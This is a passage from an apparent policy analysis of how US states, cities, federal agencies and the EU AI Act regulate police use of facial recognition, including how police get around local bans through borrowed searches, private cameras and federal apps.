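Utah's law is harder to interpret. The Utah Legislature's *Public Surveillance Prohibition Amendments* (2024) requires a warrant and a public written policy before a government body can use biometric software to identify people from "surveillance information", meaning information gathered by digitally monitoring an area. Laperruque reads this as covering all police use of facial recognition. The Tenth Amendment Center (2024), a group that campaigns to limit federal power, says the law explicitly excludes facial recognition.

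The bill excludes biometric surveillance from an older Utah law's definition of "facial recognition comparison", but it does not exclude faces from biometric surveillance. Laperruque's reading still seems too broad, because the older law remains in force. That law lets police request a search of government photographs without a warrant if they state in writing why there is a "fair probability" that the person is connected to a felony, a violent crime or a threat to life (Utah LexGraph's *Government Use of Facial Recognition Technology*).

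The most natural reading is that the rule depends on the source of the image. Police need a warrant for a still from a street camera, but only the written request for a photograph that a witness took at a party. If they compare the party photograph with pictures that a private company collected from the internet, neither law seems to apply, because the older one covers only government databases.

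Utah's warrant rule also has wide exceptions. Police don't need a warrant at airports, courthouses, public schools, police buildings or government-owned critical infrastructure, or when they have documented suspicion that a specific person is threatening serious violence. Laperruque warns that these exceptions could allow live scanning of crowds.

### Maryland's crime list and notice to defendants

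Before 2024, each police agency in Maryland set its own facial recognition policy, much as forces in England and Wales do now. In April 2024, the legislature unanimously passed a statewide law after supporters and critics reached an agreement, according to the Security Industry Association's *Maryland Set to Enact Nation’s Strongest Regulations for Law Enforcement Use* (2024). The law took effect that October.

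Maryland's *Criminal Procedure* law limits police facial recognition searches to listed crimes, including violent crimes, human trafficking, child abuse, stalking, hate crimes, some weapons offences and importing fentanyl. The list also includes any criminal act that presents "a substantial and ongoing threat to public safety or national security", which police could interpret broadly. Officers may not use live facial recognition in criminal investigations. They can compare a photograph with mugshots and driving-licence pictures, but can use other databases only under an agreement about how the owner collects its images.

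Prosecutors must tell defendants whether police used facial recognition, which system and databases they used, and every result that led to further investigation. Defence lawyers can use this information to challenge the match. But they may never learn about the other faces on the candidate list, even if one belonged to a better suspect, because prosecutors only have to disclose results that officers followed up.

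Under the law, courts generally cannot admit the result of an unlawful search, or evidence that police found because of it. Anyone can sue an agency to make it comply. Agencies must audit themselves every year and publish the number of searches, the types of crime and the number of possible matches that led to further action. They don't have to publish how many of those matches identified the wrong person.

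### No arrest on a match alone

The most common American rule, and one of the weakest, prohibits police from using a facial recognition match as the sole basis for an arrest. At the end of 2024, seven states had this rule: Alabama, Colorado, Maine, Maryland, Montana, Virginia and Washington.

The arrest of Robert Williams in Michigan in January 2020 shows the rule's weakness. Police searched an image of a thief in a Detroit watch shop, and the system returned Williams's expired driving-licence photograph. An expert witness later testified that Williams was only the ninth-best match, according to the Royal Examiner's *Facial Recognition in Policing is Getting State-by-State Guardrails*. Detectives showed a line-up containing the photograph to a security contractor, who picked Williams despite not having been at the scene. Police held Williams for 30 hours without having checked where he was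 on the day of the theft.

A rule against arresting on a match alone might not have prevented this, because the police also had the contractor's identification, though that depended on the match. Margaret Kovera, a psychologist who studies eyewitnesses, explains in the same article that a search of millions of faces finds people who look very much like the suspect, so a witness can easily pick the wrong person.

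Montana lets officers combine a match with "other information and evidence", which could include a line-up held only because of the match. Maryland requires additional evidence that police obtained independently, which arguably rules out such a line-up. Maryland also forbids officers from telling a witness before a line-up that facial recognition picked out the suspect. Detroit went further in its settlement with Williams, and now requires other evidence before officers may put a matched person in a line-up.

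### What the rules mean for one detective

Suppose a detective has a clear still from a shop's security camera showing an unknown man committing a crime. The table gives the most likely result under each rule.

| Where the detective works | The man steals a watch without violence | The man stabs a shop assistant |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | No search | No search |
| Montana | No search, because theft is not a listed crime | Search with a warrant |
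| Utah | Search with a warrant, but the theft must be a felony if the detective uses government photographs | Search with a warrant |
| Maryland | No search, unless the theft is part of a substantial and ongoing threat | Search without a warrant |
| A state with no law | Depends on the department's policy and any city rule | Depends on the department's policy and any city rule |

A stabbing is equally serious everywhere, so local conditions do not explain why one detective needs a judge's approval to run a facial recognition search, another does not, and a third cannot run one at all. But San Francisco's supervisors chose their rule in a public vote, and residents who disagree can vote them out.

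### Fifteen states, and then no more

Laperruque counted 15 states with limits on police use of facial recognition at the end of 2024. Some have several limits, so they appear in more than one row.

| Limit on police use | Number | States |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant, probable cause or court order | 4 | Maine, Massachusetts, Montana, Utah |
| Serious crimes only | 6 | Illinois, Maine, Maryland, Montana, Utah, Vermont |
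| Notice to defendants | 5 | Colorado, Maryland, Montana, New Jersey, Washington |
| Testing and accuracy standards | 2 | Colorado, Virginia |
| No arrest on a match alone | 7 | Alabama, Colorado, Maine, Maryland, Montana, Virginia, Washington |
| Only weaker limits, such as a ban on use with body cameras | 3 | Minnesota, New Hampshire, Oregon |

Only Montana combines a warrant requirement, a limit on which crimes qualify, a notice requirement and a ban on arrests based on a match alone. New Jersey's rule comes from a court rather than its legislature. In *New Jersey v. Arteaga* (2023), an appellate court held that defendants have a right to know that police used facial recognition, because prosecutors must hand over evidence that might help the defence.

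Classifying these laws involves some judgement. Washington's 2020 law was the first state law to curb police use sharply, and Insurance Journal's *Washington Governor Signs Facial Recognition Law Curbing Use* (2020) reported that it required a warrant. Laperruque leaves it out of the warrant row, probably because the requirement covers continuing surveillance and real-time identification, not an ordinary search of a photograph. The ACLU of Maine, part of the American Civil Liberties Union, described the law, which Microsoft backed, as authorising police use.

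The number of states with limits on police facial recognition rose from one in 2017 to about a dozen in 2022 and 15 in 2024, and appears not to have risen since. Reason Foundation's *Our privacy laws need upgrades to address the spread of facial recognition* (2026) also counted 15, which leaves 35 states without clear statewide rules. Hawaii's legislators introduced a bill in January 2026 and referred it to committees, but Civil Beat's *SB 2049* (2026) shows no progress since then. In New Jersey, sponsors of a bill told a reporter in November that they wanted to understand how police use the technology before choosing restrictions (Janoski, *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software*, 2026).

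City rules seem to have levelled off even earlier. The Star's *US states push back against use of facial recognition by police* (2021) counted nearly two dozen cities with limits on government use in May 2021. The Security Industry Association's *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) counted 23 local jurisdictions and 13 states in December 2025. The association represents companies that sell the technology and counts laws that specifically address it, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the others. They are also separate from the count of 23 states that restrict companies' collection of biometric data.

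### Reversals and lapses

New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020 and allowed it again 19 months later. A month before the ban, local journalists had revealed that the police were using the technology despite having denied it for years, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* (2020). The council had already been working on a surveillance ordinance for most of the year, and it cut the original draft heavily before passing the ban.

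By July 2022, New Orleans had recorded 145 murders in six months, the highest rate of any American city. The police, the mayor and business groups argued that a shrinking force needed more tools, according to Police Magazine's *New Orleans Council Approves Police Use of Facial Recognition* (2022). The council voted 4–2 to let officers request facial recognition searches when investigating any of 39 listed crimes. Insurance Journal (2022) noted that the council had passed its ban on the technology when crime was low.

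The murder rate did not show whether facial recognition would reduce crime. The ACLU of Louisiana said that the police and the ordinance's sponsors had admitted they had no evidence that it would. The group opposed the change and may have described the admission in the strongest terms, but the public case for the reversal rested on the murders and on the police's view that the tool was useful. If murders had fallen in 2021 and 2022, the ban would probably have survived, even though the technology would have been the same.

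The New Orleans council added safeguards a few weeks later. An early draft required a judge to approve each search, but the city's criminal judges objected that they did not understand the technology well enough. The final version, which passed 6–0, only urges the court to accept a role, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022). The judges' worry was reasonable, but the change left the police to approve their own searches. The New Orleans Police Department's draft policy, *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*, requires an officer of at least lieutenant's rank to approve searches for listed crimes.

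The council also ordered criminal justice agencies to send it raw data every month, which gave it a better chance of judging the new rule than it had of judging the ban. In 2025, after news that a private camera network had been sending alerts to officers, the city considered allowing live facial recognition, but the council put off the decision that September (Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025)).

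Virginia also loosened its restrictions, but its original law had provided for this. In 2021 the legislature barred local police from buying or using facial recognition unless a later statute expressly authorised it, which paused use until legislators agreed on terms. They passed that statute in 2022, and local police can now search for listed purposes, using software that has reached a true-positive rate of at least 98% in federal tests and performs similarly across demographic groups.

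Of the three changes, Virginia's relied most on evidence, since legislators based the new rule on test results. But those tests measured how well the software performed, and could not show whether investigations had suffered during the year without it. The 98% standard also sets no explicit limit on false positives, and a looser match threshold makes a high true-positive rate easier to reach.

A 2019 California law banned facial recognition on police body cameras for three years from January 2020. Phil Ting, who wrote the law, had first proposed a permanent ban and wanted to act before the technology became a major problem. According to Police Magazine (2019), it was unclear whether any police agency in the state was using the technology. The ban expired in January 2023, and the legislature has not replaced it.

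An expiry date on a law can help legislators learn from it if somebody collects evidence before that date. California's ban covered something that few or no police were doing, so it produced very little evidence, and legislators had hardly any more in 2023 than in 2019. The ban was due to end unless they voted to keep it, so it could end without a crime wave or a study.

### What federal law does

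No general federal statute governs police facial recognition, but the federal government supplies images and advice. The FBI's system held about 411 million photographs, according to Mehrotra. A 2017 Justice Department report warned that misuse could expose police agencies to lawsuits, but such advice does not bind city or state police.

Federal agencies mostly follow internal policies, and the Reason Foundation points out that they can change these without public debate. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, for example, has a policy against identifying people during live body-camera streams, but its officers can search the recording afterwards. The policy can therefore only delay the identification of someone filmed at a protest, and a new agency head could withdraw it without asking Congress. Montana's warrant requirement is state law, so a police chief cannot drop it.

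Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed federal limits. The Facial Recognition Act of 2025 would require a warrant for searches of official photo databases, and the head of the police agency would have to approve an application before it went to court (congress.wiki). The Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, which five Democrats reintroduced on 25 September 2026, would stop federal agencies from using biometric surveillance unless Congress explicitly authorised it (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*). It would also withhold some federal grants from states that do not pass matching bans (Mills, 2026, *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*).

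The grants matter because Congress can attach conditions to money but cannot constitutionally order states to pass laws. If the moratorium passed, many states would probably adopt bans to keep their funding. The bans would then spread through coercion rather than learning, so their adoption would be weak evidence of whether they work. Earlier versions failed, and the renewed bill had not passed by early December 2026.

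### When a state overrides a city

States have much more power over their cities than Congress has over states. A state legislature can generally override a city's policing rules, including a ban on facial recognition. A city can keep stricter rules if state law sets only minimum restrictions, but not if it also sets the maximum.

Maryland's law appears to let cities adopt stricter rules. It requires each agency to comply with "applicable local laws", so the legislature evidently expected local rules to continue, although the Security Industry Association described the law as a uniform statewide policy. Montana's statute allows local police to use facial recognition but does not require them to, so a city council there could probably still ban it. Either state could later amend its law to bar stricter local rules without any vote in the cities.

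A state law on another subject can also limit a city's facial recognition rules. A new Louisiana immigration law was one of the complications when New Orleans delayed its decision on live facial recognition. A city may forbid its police to use face matches for immigration enforcement, while the state requires them to cooperate with federal agents.

### The arguments over bans

Police say that facial recognition gives them a lead when they have only a picture. Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project, which works on police accountability, said in an article by Paige Gross, republished by the Royal Examiner, that officers describe it as essential to solving crimes. Police in New Orleans argued that several layers of human review would prevent misidentification. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, said in 2019 that San Francisco should have put safeguards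 on the technology instead of banning it, which would leave the city with outdated tools.

The strongest argument against a ban is that it treats all uses alike. It stops police from searching for a murderer caught clearly on camera as well as from identifying protesters, although requiring a warrant or limiting searches to listed crimes can distinguish between the two.

Civil-liberties groups reply that safeguards fail in practice. At least seven people in the United States are known to have been wrongly arrested after a match. In 2026 the ACLU filed two more lawsuits over such arrests, in Maryland and Florida. In the seven earlier cases, a person reviewed the match but police did not investigate further. Nate Wessler of the ACLU attributes this partly to automation bias, the tendency to believe a computer even after being warned that it may be wrong. The ACLU of Northern California's *San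 Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban* adds that face surveillance would deter people from political activity and expose immigrants to deportation.

More accurate software should reduce wrongful arrests, but it also makes it easier to track people. Brian Hofer, who chaired Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission, said in 2019 that his biggest concern was that the technology would "get too good". People who mainly fear mistakes might therefore accept police use of the technology under strict testing rules and a requirement for independent evidence before an arrest, while those who share Hofer's worry would want a ban, or at least a warrant requirement, however accurate the software became.

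The count of seven wrongful arrests is certainly too low, because police often conceal their use of the technology and an innocent person may never learn why officers came. The number of crimes that facial recognition has solved is just as uncertain, since most states do not require police to count searches or record whether they led to a conviction or a mistake. A legislator comparing San Francisco's ban, Montana's warrant rule and Maryland's crime list would not find figures showing how many crimes each left unsolved or how many wrongful arrests each prevented.

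## Ways around local rules: borrowed searches, private cameras and federal agents

San Francisco's ban applies only to the city's own departments, so it does not restrict police in adjacent Daly City, federal agents working in San Francisco, or shops with cameras. A detective in a city with a ban can therefore still get a face match if another police agency, a private operator, a federal agent or a foreign police force runs the search.

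A detective who asks for a borrowed search sometimes breaks the local rule, but in other cases the rule doesn't cover the request. A city can discipline officers who break the rule, but it can prevent requests the rule doesn't cover only by changing the rule.

### Searches by another police agency

The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that officers in San Francisco and in Austin, Texas, which banned police use of facial recognition in 2020, had repeatedly asked police in neighbouring towns to run facial recognition searches on photographs of suspects. San Francisco police had asked for at least five searches since 2019, and none produced a match. Some of San Francisco's requests went to the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, which serves police agencies across the region, and others to the Daly City police, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial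 recognition asking others*. A neighbouring department ran at least 13 searches for Austin police.

The local news site SFist's *Report SFPD skirting SF's facial recognition ban* (2024) called the San Francisco searches illegal. They were illegal under the ordinance's 2019 wording, because officers had requested them. The city later narrowed the ban to its own software and devices, so the same request would probably be lawful today. The legality of each of the five searches may therefore depend on whether it took place before that change.

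Other cities' bans let police use outside systems from the start. The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) examined 17 local bans and what police believed they could still do under them. Pittsburgh's rule exempts databases and technology run by another government body, so a Pittsburgh detective may use a state system that the city could not run itself. The bans in Madison, Wisconsin, and Alameda, California, also do not cover other agencies' systems. Boston's stricter rule lets officers use evidence from someone else's face search in a specific investigation, but only if no city official produced or requested it.

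Cities have a practical reason for such exemptions. After the FBI published photographs of people who had attacked the US Capitol in January 2021, Miami police assigned two detectives to run the faces through Clearview AI. If one of those searches had named a man in Boston, police there might have had to ignore the name or refuse to help the FBI arrest him without an exemption. Boston's wording avoids that problem, while Pittsburgh's goes much further by also permitting searches that the city's own detectives request.

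### A match from West Fargo

Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, spent more than five months in custody in 2025 over bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, a city she says she has never visited. Ratanpal (2026), of MPR News, reported how she became a suspect. Fargo police had no facial recognition software of their own and relied on state and federal databases. Police in West Fargo, a separate city, were investigating a similar fraud and ran the suspects' fake identity documents through their own software, which pointed to Lipps. West Fargo uses Clearview AI, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026). A Fargo detective then compared surveillance video with Lipps's social media accounts and driving-licence photograph, and she became a suspect in the Fargo case too.

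Fargo police at first said they had used the right safeguards. On 24 March 2026 their chief, Dave Zibolski, admitted mistakes. He said the department's leaders had not known that West Fargo had bought Clearview and would not have allowed its use. His detectives had wrongly assumed that West Fargo's report had enough supporting evidence, and nobody had checked the surveillance photographs with the state's face-search centre.

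West Fargo ran the search for its own case and Fargo had no ban to avoid, so this was probably not forum shopping. It was a spillover, in which one small city's choice of software helped to jail a woman in another state who could vote in neither city. Borrowed results are also harder to judge than in-house ones, because a detective who receives a name may not know how good the image was, what threshold the software used or how many other candidates it returned. Each department can assume that the other checked the result.

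The day after Zibolski's admission, the Fargo Police Department issued a new policy, *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026). Officers may now send images only to approved intelligence centres, such as the state's own or the FBI, and may not use other police agencies or private services. They must record which agency ran each comparison and how many leads it produced, and a commander must review the searches every month. But the policy has no explicit rule for a name that another department volunteers, which seems to be how the Lipps lead arrived, though officers may treat any match only as a lead. The list of approved centres also ends in "etc.", so the department can lengthen it without a public decision.

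Lipps sued Fargo and a city detective in September, according to Ratanpal's *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (2026). By 2 December the city had asked a federal judge to dismiss the $10 million suit, Electric 94.9 reported in *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

### Private cameras in New Orleans

Project NOLA, a New Orleans non-profit run by former police officer Bryan Lagarde, has a network of about 5,000 cameras, many on private businesses. More than 200 of them can recognise faces, and the system can alert police officers on their phones when a camera detects someone on Project NOLA's watchlist. Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI* (2025) reported that police had used information from the network for at least two years before the Washington Post revealed the arrangement in May 2025.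 The alerts had played a part in dozens of arrests.

The city's 2022 ordinance, which replaced its 2020 ban, let officers request facial recognition searches for listed crimes but did not let them use the technology for live surveillance. Some officials argued that police had not broken the ordinance because the city neither owned the cameras nor had a contract with Lagarde, according to Davis Vanguard's *ACLU Criticizes New Orleans Police for Using Facial Recognition in Secret* (2025). That argument is weak because, as Reason quotes the ordinance, police may not "utilize" a face surveillance system, which it defines as "any computer software or application that performs face surveillance". The definition doesn't mention ownership, and an officer who acts on a live alert is using the system in the ordinary sense of the word.

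The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, told NPR that she had decided in April 2025, before the Post's story, that the cooperation might violate the ordinance, and had paused it (Michigan Public, 2025). She promised that officers would get no real-time alerts until the department knew it was within the law. The city council then considered Ordinance 35,137, which would have authorised the alerts. Agaro (2025) argued in *Project Dystopia*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), that the existing use clearly violated the 2022 ordinance. The proposed ordinance was withdrawn, so the 2022 rule stayed in force.

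Officers continued to use Project NOLA after the pause. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026), written for the ACLU, describes emails that the privacy researcher Matthew Wollenweber obtained through public records requests. As late as November 2025, seven months after the pause, officers were sending Lagarde photographs of suspects to find. In one email, Lagarde told a detective that he had "reactivated your account". Wollenweber says his requests also showed that the department never ordered officers to stop. The department dismissed his complaints about the officers involved, saying that sending a photograph was not a "use" of facial recognition.

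The emails are good evidence of searches after the pause, but weaker evidence that the live alerts resumed. Kirkpatrick had promised to stop real-time alerts, and an officer who emails a photograph is asking for a search, which could comply with the pause and still break the ordinance. Stanley presumes that the use continued into 2026 because nothing indicates that it stopped, but he acknowledges having no proof. Wollenweber has received no records from after November.

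The arrangement also avoided most of the controls that apply to a police system. Wollenweber told Stanley that Project NOLA has no process for adding people to its watchlist and no audits, and that staff have added people from an arrested man's social media because he looked like a gang member. Whereas an authorising officer in England has to justify a watchlist in writing, a private citizen decides who is on the New Orleans list, and public records laws may not cover his files. Wollenweber also found shared passwords, and videos of suspects in online folders that anyone could open.

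A private match can lead to an arrest without any arrangement with the police. Officers in Reno, Nevada, arrested Jason Killinger after the Peppermill casino's system matched his face, and the ACLU and the Innocence Project have taken up his lawsuit (Burt, 2026, *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR*). Nevada is not among the 15 states that limit police use of facial recognition, so the officers had no such state rule to avoid. Even in a state with limits, a rule about which systems police may run would not have covered a phone call from a casino.

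### Federal agents with a phone app

A city or state generally cannot tell federal agents how to do federal work. Illinois lets its own police run face searches only for serious crimes, but federal immigration officers in the state have scanned people in the street with an app called Mobile Fortify. An officer points a phone at someone's face, and the app searches government databases and returns the person's details, including whether they have been ordered to leave the country. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection both use it. *Video shows immigration agents using facial recognition on minors* (Rivera, Markoff and colleagues, 2026) reported that Border Patrol agents had used facial recognition on teenagers outside a high school in Aurora, Illinois.

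Vanderbilt Law School's *Eyes Everywhere* cites a claim by Illinois and Chicago that ICE has used the app in the field more than 100,000 times. ICE had previously limited facial recognition to ports of entry and investigations such as child sexual exploitation. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees both agencies, told the Washington Post that strict limits apply to the data. But under an internal department document, people cannot decline a scan, and the government will keep the images, including those of citizens, for 15 years.

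Illinois and Chicago sued the department in January 2026. The Illinois Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) lists a "Biometric Scanning Policy" among the practices it challenges, along with roving patrols, arrests without warrants and tear gas. On 30 November Judge Sara Ellis dismissed the case because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the claim. Many agents had left Illinois before the plaintiffs filed, so the risk of future misconduct was only speculative, according to the Chicago Sun-Times report quoted by Miller (2026) in *Isabel’s afternoon roundup*. Ellis did not rule on whether the scanning was lawful. The state and city have until 1 February to file again, and she urged them to concentrate on policies that agents are actively enforcing. A narrower claim about face scans might survive, but only if agents are still scanning people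 in Illinois.

Federal safeguards have weakened too. A 2023 departmental directive required bias testing and set other conditions on facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*. In a separate lawsuit filed in July 2026 over the surveillance of protesters, the plaintiffs list that directive among the policies the government has rescinded (complaint published by EPIC, 2026).

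The federal government is also giving the technology to local officers. Customs and Border Protection released a face-scanning app for state and local police in November 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) describes an internal document, obtained by Cox, on ICE's plan to give another app to potentially more than a thousand local agencies. Their officers could use it to check a person's immigration status against hundreds of millions of images.

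Agencies in the many places without limits could adopt the app with no rule to get around. In a city with a ban, whether the ban covered the app would depend on its wording. A ban on city-issued software and devices, like San Francisco's, might not cover a federal app on an officer's own phone, while a ban on any use by city officers would cover it unless they were working under federal authority. A court might then have to decide which rule applied.

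### Searches across European borders

Under the EU's Prüm II regulation, adopted in 2024, a borrowed facial recognition search must comply with the law of the searching officer's country. The regulation adds facial images to an older system through which member states' police search one another's DNA, fingerprint and vehicle records. An officer will send an image through a central router to other countries' police databases and receive a list of likely candidates to review. The search must concern an individual case, and the offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least a year under the law of the officer's country. Once the officer confirms a match, the other country normally sends identifying details within 48 hours, though it can take longer if its law requires a judge's approval.

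Suppose that country A requires a judge's approval for every face search and country B does not. A detective in A still needs approval to search B's photographs, so Prüm II gives A's police no easy way around the rule. But a detective in B can search A's photographs without approval, so people whose custody photographs are in A's database lose part of the protection that A's law gives them at home. A keeps some control, because it decides whose photographs the database holds and can require a judge's approval before it releases a name.

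Determined officers could still avoid the rule. A detective in A might persuade a colleague in B to open a related investigation and run the search there, and cross-border crime would often justify one. The system will not start until the European Commission sets a date after testing the router, so there are no records yet to show whether officers do this.

### Would police have shared searches anyway?

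Testing for forum shopping requires the number of requests before and after a ban, which nobody has published for any of these cities.

New Orleans police were borrowing searches two years before the city's ban. ACLU of Louisiana (2020) obtained nearly 50 pages of emails, going back to 2018, in which officers asked the state police to run facial recognition searches. Project NOLA began working with the police in 2023, after the council had loosened the ban. Its alerts avoided the remaining prohibition on live surveillance, but their speed may have mattered as much. A federal audit, described in ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*, found that officers made only 19 official requests for searches in 2023 and that one produced a useful match. Several investigators said the delays and poor results made them reluctant to ask again.

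Agencies also share searches where there is no ban. Florida has no statewide limit, yet the complaint in ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), over a wrongful arrest after a face match, names the sheriffs of two counties as well as the city. One is the sheriff of Pinellas County, on the opposite coast, whose office runs a search system that police across Florida use. Small departments borrow searches because buying their own system costs more. The federal agents in Illinois came to enforce immigration law and would have used their app whatever the state's rule for its own police.

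San Francisco and Austin are the most likely cases of forum shopping, because officers there asked other agencies for facial recognition searches that their own cities had banned. Few cases are known, and the count is certainly incomplete. The Post relied on records requests and anonymous sources, according to PetaPixel's *Police Are Getting Around Legally Banned Facial Recognition* (2024). Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, said of the technology, "Police are using it but not saying they are using it."

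The conclusion depends heavily on how many searches left a trace.

| City | Known searches | Yearly rate if the count is complete | Yearly rate if one search in ten left a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2019–2024 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Austin, 2020–2024 | 13 | about 3 | about 33 |

New Orleans, where officers could lawfully request searches, recorded 19 official requests in 2023. If the known counts of borrowed searches in San Francisco and Austin are nearly complete, the bans there prevented most searches. But if, for illustration, nine in ten searches went unrecorded, Austin's police borrowed more searches a year than New Orleans police officially requested, and Austin's ban may have prevented few. The comparison is rough because the cities differ in size and crime.

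The agencies that ran the searches could supply a better count, because the Daly City police and the regional intelligence centre broke no rule of their own and so have less reason to keep quiet than a detective who broke a ban. Their logs, sorted by requesting agency and year, would show whether San Francisco's requests rose after May 2019. Without those logs, the evidence suggests that bans often failed to stop existing habits of sharing, not that they created new ones.

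### Drafting that closes the gaps

Legislators can close most of these gaps, but each fix makes it harder for agencies to work together.

| Gap | Wording that would close it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| An officer asks another agency for a search | Ban requests as well as use | City detectives cannot draw on partners' tools, even for a murder |
| Another agency volunteers a match | Cover all information obtained from a facial recognition system | Police may have to ignore a correct name |
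| A private operator sends alerts | Define "use" to include receiving alerts or asking an operator to search, whoever owns the system | The rule could also catch a shop's tip about a thief |
| A local officer uses a federal app | Apply the rule to the officer, whatever the device or database | The city may clash with a state law that requires cooperation with federal agents |
| Foreign police search a stricter country's photographs | Apply the stricter country's conditions to searches of its database | Searches become slower, and every country's police must know the others' rules |

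A bill introduced in Minnesota in 2026 takes the approach in the second row, covering information obtained from a system as well as use of the system. This also removes a detective's incentive to request a result, because he could not use it.

The broad wording causes the most trouble in joint investigations. Suppose detectives from San Francisco and Daly City are investigating the same series of armed robberies, and Daly City police identify a suspect through a lawful search. Under a strict version of the Minnesota approach, the San Francisco detectives could not act on the name. They would have to leave the suspect to their Daly City colleagues or identify him by other means, even though they already knew who he was. A detective might instead describe the match as an anonymous tip, which would hide the search from the defendant and from anyone counting searches.

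A compromise would ban officers from requesting matches but let them accept one they did not ask for, provided they record who ran the search and with what software, find independent evidence before an arrest, and tell the defendant. Boston's rule already separates requested from unrequested evidence, Fargo's policy requires much of the record-keeping, and Maryland requires notice to defendants. There could be an exception for emergencies, as in Montana's warrant rule. These conditions would not have stopped West Fargo from passing on Lipps's name, but they might have stopped Fargo from relying on a search that its detectives did not understand.

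Better wording would still need enforcement. San Francisco's original ordinance already covered information from facial recognition, and officers asked for searches anyway. A rule for the agencies that run the searches might work better. The Daly City police, for example, could be required to ask whether the requesting officer's own city allows the search, refuse if it does not, and publish the number of requests from each agency. San Francisco cannot impose these duties on Daly City, but the state of California can.

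## The European Union's common ban and its national exceptions

The European Union's AI Act sets one rule for the police of its member states, as California could for the police of San Francisco and Daly City.

### When police may scan a crowd

Article 5(1)(h) of the Act forbids police to use real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, unless it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

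- finding specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- locating or identifying a suspect in a serious crime

Under the Act, a serious crime must be listed in Annex II. It must also carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned, according to the text of Article 5 reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Annex II has 16 entries, including terrorism, murder, rape, drug trafficking and armed robbery, but not ordinary theft. Because maximum sentences differ between countries, a listed crime can qualify in one country and not in another.

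Article 5 also regulates each search. Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for, and they must weigh the harm they hope to prevent against the effect on everyone the cameras scan. Before a search, they must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights, register it in an EU database, and get permission from a judge or an independent authority, who must limit the time, the area and the people on the list. In an emergency, they can start without permission but must request it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop and delete the results. Police must notify national regulators of each use, and the regulators send yearly reports to the European Commission, which publishes the totals.

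The Met's hotspot deployments would break several of these conditions, because a police officer approves them and their long watchlists include people suspected of offences such as theft.

Short lists also reduce false alerts. Scaling Mansfield's results down in proportion to length gives about one false alert per 6 million faces for a list of ten people. The Act sets no match threshold or maximum error rate, but its limit on whom police may look for helps reduce false alerts by keeping lists short.

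Under Article 5(5), a national law that opts into an exception must name the purposes and offences it covers. Countries must send these laws to the Commission within 30 days of adopting them, but the Act does not require the Commission to publish a list, so it is hard to track which countries have opted in.

The ban does not bind every member state. *Prohibited practices*, an overview by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that most of the Act's prohibitions rest on the EU's power to regulate the internal market, while the one on police biometrics rests on its power over data protection. This matters because Denmark and Ireland have treaty opt-outs from EU rules on policing. According to the Act's recitals, the ban on live use and the rule on later searches do not bind Denmark, and they bind Ireland only where it has joined the police-cooperation rules concerned.

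### The looser rule for later searches

Article 26(10) covers retrospective searches, which the Act calls "post-remote" biometric identification.

| | Live use, Article 5 | Retrospective use, Article 26(10) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Forbidden unless national law permits it | Permitted, under conditions |
| Suspects police may look for | Those suspected of listed serious crimes | Those suspected or convicted of any crime |
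| Permission | From a judge or independent authority, in advance or within 24 hours of an emergency start | From a judge or an administrative authority, in advance or within 48 hours |
| Searches that need no permission | None | The initial identification of a potential suspect from facts directly linked to the offence |
| Untargeted use | Forbidden | Forbidden without a link to a crime, criminal proceedings, a threat of a crime or a specific missing person |
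| Date of application | 2 February 2025 | 2 December 2027 |

The permission rule has little force because it exempts initial identification, the most common kind of search. A detective who has a still of an unknown thief and wants a name, for example, does not need permission. Police need it mainly when they already have a suspect and want to trace that person through recorded footage. Montana, by contrast, requires a warrant for initial identification and does not allow it for theft.

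Under both articles, police may not rely on the software's output alone to make a decision that has harmful legal effects for someone. This rule has the same weakness as its American counterparts.

The Act counts identification as live, or "real-time", if it happens without significant delay. Short delays are included so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a moment. The Commission published guidelines on the prohibitions on 4 February 2025, according to the law firm Freshfields. Under the guidelines, a delay is significant at least once the person has probably left the place where they were filmed. The ban therefore does not cover police who search the footage that evening, even if they filmed the whole crowd.

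### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

Article 26(10) was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the law postponed the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics and law enforcement. Article 26 is in the third section, so the weak conditions on retrospective searches by police will begin 16 months later than planned.

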